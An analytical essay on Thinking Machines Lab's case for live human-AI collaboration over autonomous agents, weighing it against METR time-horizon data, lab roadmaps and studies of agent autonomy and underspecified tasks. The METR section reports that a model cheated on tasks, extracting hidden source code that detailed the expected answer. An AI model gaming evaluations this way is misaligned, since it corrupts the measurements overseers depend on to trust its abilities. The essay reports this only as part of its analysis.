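# Thinking Machines' case for human-in-the-loop collaboration over autonomous AI

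## What did Thinking Machines argue in May 2026?

Thinking Machines Lab is an American AI company that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, where she was chief technology officer. Axios reported in *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) that the company launched publicly on 18 February 2025 with about 30 employees. Murati was chief executive, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was chief scientist. Investors put in $2 billion that year at a $12 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026). The company's first product was Tinker, a tool for fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on one's own examples. Tinker was still its only product in March 2026, when Nvidia bought a stake of undisclosed size, as Axios noted in *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). By then two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, had returned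 to OpenAI, and most observers had dismissed the company, as the newsletter The AI Daily Brief recalled in *Towards AI That Can Actually Interact* (2026).

In its founding statement, which is also on its website, Thinking Machines Lab promised "multimodal systems that work with people collaboratively" (systems that handle sound and images as well as text) instead of a focus "solely" on fully autonomous ones. Fifteen months later, in May 2026, the company first made the case for this approach and presented a model alongside it.

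Thinking Machines Lab made the argument on 11 May in *Interaction Models*, a long technical blog post announcing a research preview. The lab promised a limited preview "in the coming months" and a wider release later in the year. SiliconANGLE reported in *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions* (2026) that selected partners were getting access, which goes further than the post does. VentureBeat noted in *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* that neither the public nor businesses could use the models yet. Most readers in May therefore had only the lab's demonstration videos and its own test results to judge by. Most of the post describes the engineering, and the lab makes its case for that work in five paragraphs under the heading "The collaboration bottleneck".

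### Autonomy, the loop and taking turns

Autonomy here means an AI system's ability to carry a task from instruction to result without human input on the way. Suppose someone asks for a report on a company's sales by region, goes to lunch, and comes back to find it finished. The system worked autonomously. With a human in the loop, the same person would look in while the work was going on, notice that the regional boundaries were last year's, and say so before the mistake had spread through every chart. The timing is what matters. A careful instruction beforehand and a check afterwards do not put anyone in the loop in this sense; clarifying, correcting or deciding during the work does. (In regulation and military policy the phrase often means that a person must approve a machine's decision. The lab has something more ordinary in mind, namely getting a better report.)

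In a turn-based system, the user finishes, then the model answers, and neither takes in anything from the other meanwhile. Ordinary chatbots all work this way, and so do most commercial voice assistants, although extra software hides it. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* reports that, as the lab describes it, separate components sit between the microphone and the language model. One of them, a voice activity detector, estimates when the speaker has finished, and the utterance reaches the model only after that. The lab calls these components a harness, but "dialogue harness" is a clearer name, since the industry also uses "agent harness" for software that lets a model use tools and work through long, multi-step tasks.

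"Turn-based" and "autonomous" are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse and the lab moves quickly between them in its writing. Someone who goes back and forth with a chatbot twenty times over one difficult letter is closely involved, even though every exchange is turn-based. An agent that writes code alone for six hours is autonomous whether it received its instructions by keyboard or in live conversation. The lab therefore needs a further argument to get from "people should stay involved" to "taking turns is the problem". It argues that taking turns creates a narrow channel, which lets through too little of what a person knows and intends.

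The lab calls its remedy an interaction model, which takes in audio, video and text continuously and responds continuously. The model learns live interaction in training instead of relying on a harness for it. It is full duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time.

### How the model works

The first interaction model, TML-Interaction-Small, repeatedly takes in 200 milliseconds of input and produces 200 milliseconds of output, interleaving these slices in one long sequence. The slices include silence as well as speech, so the sequence records pauses, overlaps and elapsed time, and at every slice the model can speak, stay silent or talk over the user. This lets it remind someone to breathe in and out every four seconds, or count push-ups from a camera. Thinking Machines Lab writes that a turn-based voice system asked to count push-ups may reply "Sure thing!" and then say nothing more,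 because its detector responds only to sound and none comes. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time, which helps it respond quickly enough. The Decoder explains that a model that must respond every fifth of a second cannot also stop and reason for two minutes, so the lab paired it with a background model. The background model receives the whole conversation, not just a question. It reasons, searches the web, uses tools and sends back results as they come, while the interaction model keeps talking and brings them in when they fit what the user is doing.

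### The six premises

The lab does not number its premises. Set out in order, with the support it offers for each, they run as follows.

1. *AI labs treat autonomous work as the most important capability.* The lab's own wording is milder, that they "often" do. A note cites the paper in which METR, an independent evaluator, introduced its time horizon, a measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. METR is not one of the labs whose priorities are in question. The citation shows that somebody measures autonomy with care, and readers have to supply the ranking from their own impression of the industry.

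2. *As a result, today's models and interfaces are not optimised for people to stay involved.* Here the lab quotes a model card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests) without naming the model. Its developer had found the benefits less clear when people worked with the model interactively, partly because some thought it too slow, and had got more coding ability out of it with autonomous agent harnesses. Nothing else in the five paragraphs reports how people got on with an actual model. It is one model and one kind of work, though, and the quoted lines contain nothing about why the model turned out that way. The words "as a result" are the lab's own inference.

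3. *In most real work, users cannot specify everything they want in advance and walk away.* The whole argument leans on this sentence, and it carries no data and no citation. The nearest support comes a paragraph later, where notes quote the economist Friedrich Hayek and the political scientist James C. Scott on practical knowledge that resists being organised or written down. Those quotations suggest a reason why an instruction might leave something out. They cannot show how often it happens with AI, and "most" is a claim about how often. The lab also joins a second claim to the first, that good results benefit from a person who keeps clarifying and giving feedback. The two can come apart. If a model guesses the missing details well, or asks two good questions at the start, an incomplete instruction may do no harm.

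4. *People are pushed out because the interface has no room for them, and not because the work does not need them.* The lab offers no evidence for this either, although it is a claim about causes and, with the word "increasingly", about a trend. What it gives is a description. While the user types or speaks, a turn-based model perceives nothing of what the user is doing; while the model generates, it receives nothing new until it finishes or the user interrupts. As a description of the interface this is fair enough. But people can speak between turns, and the lab itself allows that they can interrupt, so the room is cramped and not absent. There are also rival explanations that the lab does not discuss. People may be stepping back because newer models need less help, or because watching over a machine takes up time they would sooner spend on something else.

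5. *People work best with AI when they can deal with it as they deal with each other.* The lab lists messaging, talking, listening, seeing, showing and interjecting. Its support is partly scholarly, with a note on work by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan about what makes communication between people succeed and another on Walter Ong's study of speech and writing, and partly an analogy: imagine settling a crucial disagreement by email instead of in person. All of this is about people talking to people. The lab assumes that it carries over to a person talking to a model. The list is also wider than the conclusion the lab draws from it, since messaging, its first item, is usually turn-based.

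6. *So interaction must be live, and it must be part of the model.* These are two conclusions. That interaction should be live follows from the previous premise if one accepts the point about the narrow channel. That it should be part of the model rests on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, from which the lab takes the prediction that general capabilities will outpace hand-built components such as the dialogue harness. The lab adds a practical point: the components of a harness are much less intelligent than the model they serve, so a request like "interrupt when I say something wrong" is beyond them. A voice activity detector can notice that someone has stopped talking. It has no idea whether what they said was true.

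The lab has numbers only for this last step. FD-bench tests how a model handles live conversation. One version plays the model recorded audio that includes users interrupting, users murmuring along as they listen, people talking to somebody else, and background speech. Thinking Machines Lab reports that its model scored 77.8 on this version, while the best rival it tested scored 54.3. In another version, its model took 0.40 seconds to take its turn, and the fastest rival took 0.57. On Audio MultiChallenge, which the lab uses to measure intelligence and instruction following, the model scored 43.4. That was better than every listed rival that answered without extended reasoning, but worse than the 48.5 scored by OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 with its reasoning turned up. Five of the six rivals did better than the lab's model at answering spoken questions about video clips.

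The lab also built tests for abilities that existing benchmarks miss. TimeSpeak tests whether a model can start speaking at a time the user has set. CueSpeak tests whether it can say the right words while the user is still talking, for example by giving the original-language word each time a speaker slips into another language. A response gets credit only if both its content and its timing are right. The lab also adapted three public video benchmarks, including one in which the model counts repetitions of an exercise aloud. The lab reports that no existing model could meaningfully perform any of these tasks.

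These are good tests of whether a model responds properly at the right moment, but they don't test the claims about work. No test in the post compares a person who collaborates with the interaction model on a report or a program with a person who hands the job over and waits. The lab tested its model with some care, but it mostly asserted that people need to stay in the loop. This is common in launch posts and doesn't make the claim wrong, but evidence for it will have to come from elsewhere.

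Readers can also judge the lab's diagnosis separately from its remedy. Someone who agrees that few people can say everything they want at the outset might still think that written comments on a half-finished draft are enough human involvement for most work. That person would have no particular use for a model that watches through a camera. Conversely, a live model would be worth having for translation or exercise coaching even if agents turned out to do their best office work alone.

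### What the lab concedes

Thinking Machines also values autonomous AI, though headlines about the announcement can suggest otherwise. The lab opens its sentence about users who cannot specify everything with "Autonomous interfaces are valuable". Near the end of the post, under future work, it calls agentic intelligence, the ability to plan and carry out tasks with tools, "an essential capability", and says it means to push that to the frontier as well. In the lab's design, a background model does this sort of work. It might spend several minutes on research with nobody guiding it while the user talks to another model. The user is in the loop because the conversation stays open rather than because anyone approves each step.

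The founding statement has the same balance. The word "solely" rules out only an exclusive focus on autonomy. Further down the page, Thinking Machines Lab calls model intelligence its "cornerstone" and says it is building frontier models for science and programming.

The lab holds that the field has put too much effort into what AI can do alone and too little into how people and AI work together. Evidence that people can usually say what they want at the start, or that their corrections along the way add little to the result, would count against this claim. An agent that finishes a week of programming unaided would not, because the lab never denied that such agents would come or be useful. This claim about priorities is also less precise than a claim about what machines can do, because the lab does not say how much effort on collaboration would be enough.

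The lab maintains that once interactivity is part of the model, scaling the model up makes it both smarter and a better collaborator. But by May it had publicly shown only the small version, and it said its larger pretrained models were too slow to serve in this setting. It planned to release larger models later in the year. The lab also said that very long sessions accumulate more audio and video than the model can easily manage, and that a poor internet connection spoils the experience. The difficulty with long sessions matters for the argument about work, because the jobs in which people most need to keep clarifying are often long.

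In the May post, Thinking Machines argues for keeping people involved because it leads to good results. The lab does not argue there that people should stay involved to keep AI under control, as the phrase "human in the loop" might suggest. The post treats safety as an engineering matter of training the model to refuse forbidden requests in natural-sounding speech and to hold up over long conversations.

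### How the lab's people put it

The lab's leaders emphasized somewhat different things on launch day. In Semafor's summary, Murati focused on conversation, saying that other voice models wait for users to finish before they answer, whereas Thinking Machines' models would interrupt and add context as a person might. On that account, the announcement is about a better voice assistant, and Semafor judged it as one, warning that the top labs could follow with something similar.

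The AI Daily Brief lists a post on X in which Schulman put the priorities claim most plainly, explaining why the field underemphasises the capabilities that collaboration between people and AI requires. According to Latent Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers, Schulman and two colleagues, Soumith Chintala and Horace He, framed the work as a problem of bandwidth between human and AI, the same narrow channel that the post describes. Schulman also argued for building interaction into the model, observing that many jobs that used to need a special-purpose system need no extra training once a single model takes in continuous audio, video and text and puts out audio and text. Users can then simply ask for live translation or sports commentary, which the lab gives as examples. This is a better argument for the design than the appeal to Sutton's essay, because anyone with access to the model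 can check it by asking for something its makers did not plan for.

Eight days after the launch, in *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (19 May 2026), Thinking Machines Lab wrote that most AI research in recent years had concentrated on intelligence and autonomy, "with interactivity relegated to secondary importance". This was a stronger complaint than the one in its 11 May post, since it covered most research, including at universities, rather than what AI labs often do. Neither post gives figures. The notice defines interactivity as a model's capacity to communicate in real time, in different modalities, in a way that people find intuitive. By that definition, a chatbot that asks excellent clarifying questions in writing, one turn at a time, would hardly count as interactive, however much it helped people say what they wanted.

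Thinking Machines Lab also offered to fund work on the gap it saw, through several grants of $100,000, each with $25,000 of credit for Tinker, for researchers who applied by 19 June. It asked for independent tests of live interaction in real-world use, ways to catch dangerous requests across sound and video in time to respond, and better ways for AI systems to explain complicated results on screen. It also asked for methods of steering agents during long tasks. The lab wrote that current agents are optimised to perform such tasks "autonomously without incorporating human feedback", and it wanted to know how people could follow an agent's progress and redirect it while it runs. This request is closer to the case of the sales report and the outdated regions than anything in the demonstration videos. Someone in that position needs to see what the agent is doing and be able to redirect it, and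 a written message might work as well as a spoken one.

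## Do AI labs put autonomy first, and does that push people out?

Thinking Machines Lab cites only METR's time horizon to support its claim about what AI labs value most. Much of what people believed in 2026 about how far AI can work alone came from a single chart of that measure, so it matters how METR produces the measure and what METR had to leave out to make it work.

### How METR computes a time horizon

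Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating a model by how long people take over the tasks it can complete. (The lab cites the first version, from March 2025, whose title did not yet contain the word "Software".)

METR starts with well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times on each task as that task's length, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times. A model then attempts every task several times, six in the current procedure, inside an agent harness.

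METR now has a length and a success rate for each task. It fits a curve to them that gives the model's chance of success, $p$, on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the values that best fit that model's results. Success normally falls as tasks get longer, so $b$ is positive. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. That happens when $a=b\ln t$, so the horizon is $H=e^{a/b}$. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of $H\cdot 4^{-1/b}$, which is always shorter. Because $a$ and $b$ determine both horizons, the 80% figure isn't really a separate measurement. In a note on the measure's limitations by one of the paper's main authors, METR (2026) warned that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks.

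A model's success rate on tasks near its 50% horizon can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes. A year later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

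As models improved, METR began to run short of tasks that they failed, which it needs to find where a model's success rate drops. In the enlarged set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. According to Metavert, METR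 had published no usable time horizon for any newer frontier model as of October.

### Nobody to ask

The models METR tests work without human help. According to its note on limitations, METR has "no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human", so a model can't ask what the instructions meant and nobody checks its work partway through. METR therefore says its tasks can't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could manage a three-year project entirely alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

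METR also gives complete instructions so that the tasks are fair to people and models. That is reasonable in a test, but it excludes the situation Thinking Machines considers typical of work, where the user hasn't managed to specify everything. A model could have a time horizon of a month and still produce the wrong sales report from a vague request. The chart therefore doesn't show whether people can say in advance what they want.

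METR acknowledges that its tasks resemble what a new hire or freelancer could do with little background, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with the project and tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot fully put into words). It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes from such gaps that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too harsh, since a rise from seconds to hours on programming tasks is a large change, though it is a change in what models do unaided.

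The name "time horizon" also misleads people. An agent with a 12-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so it does not work alone for 12 hours. The horizon also doesn't measure how much supervision the agent needs. METR expects that a model needing half as many interventions would fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take a person longer.

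### What the labs say they are aiming for

The labs' own statements are better evidence of their priorities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says OpenAI has already reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's training also suggests that autonomy is a priority. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Laid Out Its 2026 Roadmap* describes GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for OpenAI's coding agent, as tuned for long jobs across many files.

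OpenAI also reports progress in terms of autonomy. Its November sequel, *Research acceleration* (2026), leads with the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Still, a company that sets such goals and measures its progress this way cares a great deal about autonomy, so premise 1 looks right for OpenAI's work on coding and research.

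This does not mean people are no longer involved. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The autumn figures varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

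Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR, which examined the company's internal data from August to October, saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to estimate how long a task can be before agents drop below 80% success in ordinary use. The estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who start a task without prior context, and an expert in the particular field might need as little as a tenth of the time. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real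 work. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for, among other things, tasks that researchers had left ambiguous. If Thinking Machines is right that ambiguous requests are a normal part of the job, the lower, unadjusted figure is more informative.

OpenAI does say that people should stay involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that automated research must keep "people a part of the continued improvement process", as Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’* reported. But Pachocki was writing about who controls the future of AI. Someone could want people to keep that control and still want agents to do the work without help.

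### The model card, in context

Thinking Machines quotes a model card without naming it and links to a PDF on Anthropic's site. Apart from the model's name, the quotation is identical to a paragraph in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, and this match is the basis for identifying the source. Anthropic had decided not to make the model generally available. The observations come from Anthropic staff using the model, with some outside testing, and Anthropic presents them as illustrative, not as a formal evaluation.

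Just before the quoted lines, Anthropic describes how well the model works alone. Engineers could give it an objective and leave it to investigate, write the code, test it and report back. Early testers said they could, for the first time, "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours. Anthropic then qualifies this praise by saying that the benefits were less clear in hands-on use.

Thinking Machines takes this as a sign of neglect. A developer that cared most about working alongside people would presumably not have built a model that works so much better when left alone. Anthropic's text can also be read to mean that the model is most valuable when it works autonomously, and that waiting at the keyboard is a poor way to use it. The only complaint in the text is slowness, so faster answers might have satisfied those users without any change to the interface. Thinking Machines could reply that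 its interaction model provides that speed, but difficult code would go to the background model, and a programmer would still have to wait for it.

The passage doesn't show which of these readings is right, because Anthropic was comparing two ways of using one model, while premise 2 is about what happens when developers train for one aim and not another.

A little further on, Anthropic makes a point that would have supported Thinking Machines Lab's case better. The model's mistakes had become subtler and took longer to find, and several engineers said that the bottleneck had moved from the model to their own ability to check its work and steer agents. The model also tended to write tersely and leave out context the reader lacked, though prompting could correct this. The lab argues that the narrow channel also limits how much of a model's work people can understand, and these engineers had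 that problem. It's less obvious that they needed a model that talks, since clearer notes in the code would also have helped.

The same chapter, however, contains some evidence that people could work well with this model. Researchers reported brainstorming with it as they would with a colleague, even though it outputs only text, and it sometimes spotted things they had missed. The evidence is thin because Anthropic had the model describe itself based on staff discussions.

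### What programmers do when they can choose

Three months before the lab's post, Anthropic published much better evidence about whether people leave the loop. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions across Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off and let it run. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did so fully in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn here is one stretch of work by Claude, which lasts until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.)

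Anthropic's explanation is that new users check every step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and Anthropic accepts that they may bring it harder tasks.

Claude Code also stopped of its own accord. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The commonest were these:

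| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something technical that it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
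| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

So nearly a third of interruptions were for the kind of correction Thinking Machines has in mind. Given the interruption rates, that is perhaps two or three turns in a hundred. But the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and corrections typed between turns don't count as interruptions. The complaint about slowness also appears here, as the second most common reason for interrupting.

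These figures are hard to reconcile with a strong version of premise 2. By February at least one leading lab was working on the problem. Its product asked questions, took corrections during the work and had a "Plan Mode", in which the agent sets out its plan before it changes anything. Anthropic also says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. It cautions that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and it would take experiments to find out whether such questions improve the result. A weaker version of the premise survives, which is that none of this was live in Thinking Machines' sense, with the model watching and listening while the user worked.

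### Shut out, or stepping back?

According to premise 4, people leave because the interface has no room for them, although the work still needs them. If that were generally true, results should get worse as people leave. But among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models that need less help would explain both changes. This evidence is limited because the users were the developer's own employees, Claude judged the successes, and more help might have raised the success rate further.

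Claude Code's default settings also count against the premise, because the tool asks a new user for permission before every action. Many users want less involvement than that and choose to let it do more without asking. Anthropic believes that people grant agents less autonomy than the models could handle. Claude Code's longest turns, the top one in a thousand, went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, along with product improvements.

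At peak times, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running four or more agents at once, according to November figures reported by Infobae. Someone running four agents has chosen to divide their attention, and a live conversation with one agent would take up most of it. People may be able to stay involved with an agent but have more useful things to do.

One result in Anthropic's study does support Thinking Machines' view. Among agents that other companies had built, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, where they might be expected to be most useful. (Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.) Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are very many steps, and also that experienced users, who grant more independence, may bring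 more of the complex tasks. The first explanation concerns the interface, since a person who can't sensibly approve 300 separate actions, and has no better way to follow the work, is being pushed out in roughly the sense Thinking Machines means. But the remedy might be a good summary and a way to redirect the agent, which Thinking Machines asked for in its grants notice, and neither requires speech or a camera.

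Choice and interface are also harder to separate than premise 4 suggests. A researcher may start a second agent because the first is slow, and it would be odd to call that purely a preference for autonomy. Usage records can't separate the two, because they show the corrections people made but not the ones they would have made if the work had been easier to follow. To find those, someone would have to give similar people the same model and tasks, improve only the tools for watching and steering, and see whether they stayed more involved and got better results.

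At least in programming, people have been able to think together with a model through the turn-based interface. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

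Programming is a favourable case for stepping back, though, because a programmer can run the code afterwards and see whether it works. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from other companies' products, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking the result may take considerable effort, and sometimes as much expertise as producing it. A lawyer who returns to a finished contract may have to redo much of the reasoning to find a faulty clause, so lawyers have more reason than programmers to be there while the agent works.

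## Why can't users say everything they want in advance?

A manager who asks an agent for a report on sales by region can leave something out for three reasons. The manager may know that the regional boundaries changed in January but forget to mention it. They may recognize a persuasive chart but be unable to describe one. Or they may not realize that returned goods matter until they see a draft that counts them as sales.

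Thinking Machines Lab treats all these omissions as a single problem, to be solved by a person who stays involved and keeps clarifying. But each omission calls for something different. A well-chosen question would bring out the new boundaries. Offering a choice between four samples might reveal what the perfect chart looks like, though no question will. For the returns, somebody has to produce a draft, because the manager won't have an opinion until there is one.

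### The older arguments

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the oldest source the lab cites, Hayek argued that a central planning board could never gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because so much of it concerns temporary local circumstances. For example, one person knows of an idle machine, another knows of surplus stock, and a shipper makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers.

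Each of these people could say what they know in a sentence, but there are too many such facts, spread across too many people, and they go out of date before anyone can collect them. Hayek says this knowledge can't enter into statistics because statistics lump unlike things together, which an ordinary sentence need not do. So his essay supports the first reason for an incomplete instruction and has little bearing on the second.

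Hayek's argument also transfers awkwardly to one person and one AI system. The manager has perhaps a few dozen relevant facts to pass on, and the agent may be able to read the company's files. Hayek did think that local knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it, which is close to the lab's position. But he admired prices for how little they convey. When tin becomes scarce, its users need only learn that it costs more, and they use less without knowing why. That makes Hayek an odd authority for a complaint about narrow communication channels. The essay's point that plans need revising because circumstances keep changing helps the lab more, since an instruction for a two-week task has far more time to go out of date than one for a ten-minute task.

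Practical know-how, which Scott calls *metis*, is a central subject of *Seeing Like a State* (1998), his account of why grand official schemes such as Soviet collective farming failed. One of his illustrations is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow the regulations to the letter and do nothing else, so very little gets done. The written rules were never enough to run the workplace, and the staff had been supplying the rest from experience. The strike is good evidence that instructions leave things out even when experts have had years to write them, but weaker evidence that whoever gives the instructions must stay involved, because staff normally fill the gaps unsupervised. An AI system with the same experience could presumably do so too. Current models have learned a great deal of general know-how from human writing, but they usually lack local know-how.

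The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the second reason famous in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but can't explain how. Polanyi discussed an apparent counterexample, the police picture kits that let a witness assemble a face by choosing printed noses and mouths the witness can't describe. He thought his point survived, since the witness knew the face before having any means of conveying it. But the kit is relevant to AI design because it lets people convey tacit knowledge with hardly any conversation. Software has also learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone putting the skill into words. Polanyi gives a good reason to expect gaps in written instructions, but no reason to think that only live collaboration can fill them.

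The third reason is familiar from software engineering. Fred Brooks argued in "No Silver Bullet" (1986) that the hardest part of building software is deciding precisely what to build, and that clients can't specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. David Parnas and Paul Clements observed the same year, in "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It", that people who commission software usually don't know exactly what they want and can't tell the engineers everything they do know. They added that some details emerge only once building has begun, and that outside events change the requirements anyway.

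These papers draw on professional experience and contain no measurements of how often this happens, but they describe the lab's premise better than anything the lab cites. Brooks's remedy was to build prototypes quickly and grow the software in steps, with the client trying each version. In 1986 a prototype could take months. An agent can now often produce one while the client has lunch, so clients can find out what they want by rejecting drafts, without watching any of them take shape. (Whether it costs less to ask first or to revise afterwards is a separate matter.)

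Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026, groups several of these ideas together. It describes a chef working out a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging goods and prices, and calls such knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting", with notes to Polanyi and Hayek. Much of what the shopkeeper knows is the local, fleeting kind Hayek described, which can be easy to tell an assistant, such as the fact that the school holidays start on Friday. The chef has a harder problem, because they may be unable to say what a sauce needs and may not know until they taste it.

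### What happens when details are missing

Researchers call an instruction underspecified when it leaves out something needed to produce what the user wants. Several teams have removed details from programming tasks, where tests can show whether the code works, to measure how much underspecification worsens the results.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects. Coding agents then worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with a chance to question another model, which had the full issue and played the user.

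Asking questions improved performance by up to 74% compared with working from the same vague summary without asking. This gain is relative, so an agent that resolved 20 issues in 100 without asking would resolve about 35. Agents that asked questions still did worse than they did with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. The starting point was also low by design, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to write summaries from which an agent could not solve the problem. They found that real issues that were vague to begin with tended to contain more code and error messages than these summaries. The 74% is therefore a poor guide to how much questions would help in an ordinary office.

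In that experiment the researchers made the agents ask. In another, they gave the agents full or vague issues at random and let them decide whether to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 did best. It decided correctly 89% of the time when the prompt stressed that success depended on asking, but with a more neutral prompt it failed to ask about 44% of the vague issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's usage records from early 2026, in which Claude Code often stopped to ask, suggest that newer agents ask more readily.

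The better agents also asked better questions. The two Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find in it, while DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user would not know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku resolved 26.8%.

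Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) went on to study which questions are worth a user's time. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions, and rewarded it for asking things that users could answer and that mattered to the result. Error messages seemed to matter most, though the estimates were too imprecise for a firm ranking. A separate agent did the coding, and all the questions came in one batch before it started. On 250 vague issues the results were as follows:

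| What the coding agent received | Average number of questions | Issues solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vague issue only | 0 | 22.4% |
| Answers to GPT-5 nano's questions | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Answers to CLARITI's questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full issue | 0 | 41.6% |

Three good questions closed three-quarters of the gap in success between the vague issue and the full one. With longer lists, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the model still asked 2.5 questions on average, but success dropped to 24.4%, only slightly better than asking no questions.

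This result poses a problem for premise 3. The simulated user had left out important information, but it only answered three written questions and clarified nothing during the work, so it was not in the loop in the lab's sense. A short questionnaire may be enough for details that a user knows and can state.

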